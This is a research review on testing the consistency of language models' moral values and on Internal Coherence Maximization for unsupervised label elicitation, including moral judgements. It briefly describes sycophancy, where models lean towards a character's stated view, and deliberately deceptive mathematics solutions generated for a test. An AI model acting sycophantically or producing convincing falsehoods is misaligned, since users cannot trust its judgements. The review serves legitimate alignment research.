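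For all six models, the test rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values fits the answers. In 2 to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question supported opposite choices by more than chance could explain.

Failing to reject consistency is harder to interpret than rejecting it. Qwen 3.6 27B failed in only four of the nine groups of questions, while five models failed in all nine, but Qwen's answers were on average the furthest from any single set of values for both flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied so much that 15 repetitions were often too few to distinguish a real inconsistency from noise. Even a model that passed a very precise test could have stable values that the person doesn't share.

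A tester who finds no significant difference between the scores of matched moral scenarios should therefore report how large a difference the test could have missed. The number of pairs also matters, because a small sample can miss rare failures. For each of three kinds of rule, Yuan and colleagues checked 50 sets of generated questions by hand and found no errors. At 95% confidence, this rules out only error rates above 5.8% for each kind. By the same calculation, 300 randomly chosen pairs without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 1%.

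### Labels that predict one another

One method does seem to get correct answers by searching for consistency. *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labels a set of examples without any human labels. It looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

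U = α × P − I

where P adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each label when it sees all the other labelled examples, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them.

This invented example has four claims, which form two pairs of contradictory answers, and α = 1. The formula counts each contradiction twice, once for each claim in the pair.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U |
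|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| All "true" | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| One of each pair "true", at random | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |

The method favours the correct labels when it uses both predictability and consistency. With predictability alone it would favour calling everything true, and with consistency alone it couldn't distinguish the correct labels from the random ones.

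There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to examples with labels.
3. Show the model the other labelled examples and choose the label it finds most probable.
4. If this contradicts another label, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
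5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T falls over time so that the search accepts fewer bad changes.
6. Return to step 2.

For comparisons between two things, the consistency rule is *asymmetry*, which means "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. A model that always picks the first option breaks this rule when the order is swapped. Asymmetry is weaker than transitivity, because a model can rank A over B, B over C and C over A without giving opposite verdicts on any pair.

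Wen and colleagues found that training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on correct labels for judging answers to mathematics problems and TruthfulQA questions. For judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

Another task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, while the human annotators reached 60%. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so their consistency did not indicate how often they were wrong.

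Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the better one always contained the word "sun". The model had to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. A preference for sun poems is consistent, but it isn't what "better poem" normally means in the text that the model learned from. ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. If the correct moral view of some question were as unusual in the training text as this taste in poetry, ICM would probably miss it too.

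### Goodness or shared opinion?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements in four open models. On 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, ICM's labels matched the benchmark's at least 81% of the time for every model.

The improvement on ETHICS over asking the pretrained models directly varied by task. For everyday moral judgements, accuracy rose from 65 to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 67 to 96% in Mistral 7B. On the utilitarian task, it rose only from 52 to 60% in Llama and from 49 to 60% in Mistral. That task asks which of two experiences is more pleasant, so it doesn't directly test moral judgement.

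A third benchmark combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. The pretrained models gave the wrong answer in 11.97% of cases, and versions trained further as chatbots did so in 9.85%. ICM reduced the error rate to 4.1%. However, some of these "errors" may be correct descriptions of the world. For example, a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing the law there accurately. When the statements said that people *should* have these rights, all the models made fewer errors.

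These results show that a search for coherent labels can recover a good deal of moral opinion, but not that it recovers goodness. Norm Bank's creators describe its labels as a record of what participants thought, not a standard of what is right. The short scenarios in ETHICS come from annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and its creators discarded items on which the annotators disagreed too much. We would expect a method that finds widely shared opinions to be highly accurate on the remaining items.

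*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) provides stronger evidence for this interpretation. Mahbub et al. used ICM to find the values of particular groups and gave the resulting labels to Llama 3.1 70B as examples. The model then predicted how Democrats, Republicans and independents answered survey questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples were real survey answers. For people in different countries, its accuracy was 71.7% with the ICM labels and 71.2% with real answers.

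Coherence helped in these experiments. When Mahbub and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent ones, accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight percentage points. But ICM improved predictions for both Democrats and Republicans, who can't both be right where they contradict each other on moral questions.

### When another feature is easier to find

ICM's successes come from tasks where the intended concept was prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tasks in which something else was more prominent than truth. They tested Contrast-Consistent Search, several other probes, and a method that repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. They didn't run ICM, but this last method reaches accuracy similar to ICM's with less compute.

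In one experiment, each mathematics problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues think the character's agreement had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model, and that this effect is a form of the sycophancy models often show towards users.

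Another test used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. In a test on online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

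A search for a goodness direction may therefore find political leaning or social approval instead, even when the prompt names goodness.

Another experiment mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen. Canavan and colleagues wanted confident scores for the mathematics and intermediate ones for the political claims, which they regarded as having no definite answer. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but all were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. Even if some political claims do have correct answers, as a moral realist might object, confidence that is equally high for arithmetic and disputed politics is little evidence of whether the political answers are right.

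### Where the right answers come from

ICM often produces correct labels even though it is given none. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, attribute this to the text the model was already trained on. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all of them together. ICM optimizes a closely related quantity.

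In their example, someone has to guess which sauces a person uses on burgers and chips. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips by the same margin. But everyone who uses mayonnaise on one uses it on the other, so mayonnaise on both is 30% likely, while mustard with ketchup is only 17.5% likely. The guesser would therefore choose mustard and ketchup when guessing each sauce separately, but mayonnaise on both when guessing the combination.

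Coherent answers are also easier to compress. An efficient code needs about 1.7 bits for mayonnaise twice and 2.5 bits for mustard with ketchup. Qiu and colleagues use this connection to prove a minimum accuracy for a learner that has some correct labels and favors answers with a short description. This minimum is highest when the probabilities behind the code are as close as possible to the process that produced the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is usually the best available approximation of that process.

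They note that the theorem concerns a lower bound in the worst cases, and that a method with the best bound can still do worse than others on typical problems. They haven't compared their method directly with the alternatives.

Their experiments include a promising case in mathematics. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters rated the deceptive solutions as more probable when it judged them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much solutions to related problems supported one another.

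The theory's implications for morality are less clear. In the theorem, accuracy means agreement with the process that produces the correct answers. A pretrained model approximates the process that produces human writing. In mathematics the two processes are close enough to be useful, since much of what people write about mathematics is correct. The theory supports a claim about goodness only if we also assume that human writing is a good guide to goodness.

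Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on beliefs that are coherent but false. They answer that the training text makes most such beliefs improbable, and that ideologies we now reject have almost always proved inconsistent with new observations. They give the example of the moral defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral principle, not an observation. A defender of slavery could restore consistency by rejecting universal rights, and many did reject them. To show that they should have given up slavery instead, we need a reason to trust the principle of universal rights more than the principles used to defend slavery. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the available evidence determines a single best set of beliefs.

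### Ethics has no resolution date

Paleka and colleagues could tell that the conditional check was informative and the "or" check wasn't, because they could see whether the events in their questions happened. Nobody can make the same table for moral checks without first deciding which moral verdicts are correct. Assuming that the forecasting correlations also apply to moral checks would be risky, since they didn't even hold reliably across the two sets of forecasting questions. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

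The reason for the correlation may not carry over to moral verdicts either. A more capable model may forecast better and more consistently because it has a more accurate picture of how events are connected. Its moral verdicts could become more consistent too, but this might be because it has a better picture of what people think. We would see the same improvement in consistency whether or not the verdicts had moved closer to what is right.

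Researchers can also use outcomes to decide when to stop optimizing. Qiu and colleagues found that responses sometimes became unnatural after many rounds of their method, and recommend stopping when accuracy or another desired quality starts to decline. Yuan and colleagues used real outcomes to train their model. Someone optimizing moral verdicts for coherence has no such outcomes to check against, so the verdicts could get worse without any sign of it. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failures wherever correct labels are unavailable.

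The closest substitute for an outcome in ethics is a past moral view that we are now confident was wrong. Researchers could train a model only on text from a slaveholding society, search for its most coherent set of moral verdicts, and check whether those verdicts were more strongly against slavery than the text was. If they were, that would be some evidence that seeking coherence can correct a widely shared moral mistake. The test would depend on one moral label, that slavery is wrong, which is one of the safest to assume. It would not show whether the method also corrects mistakes that most people make today.
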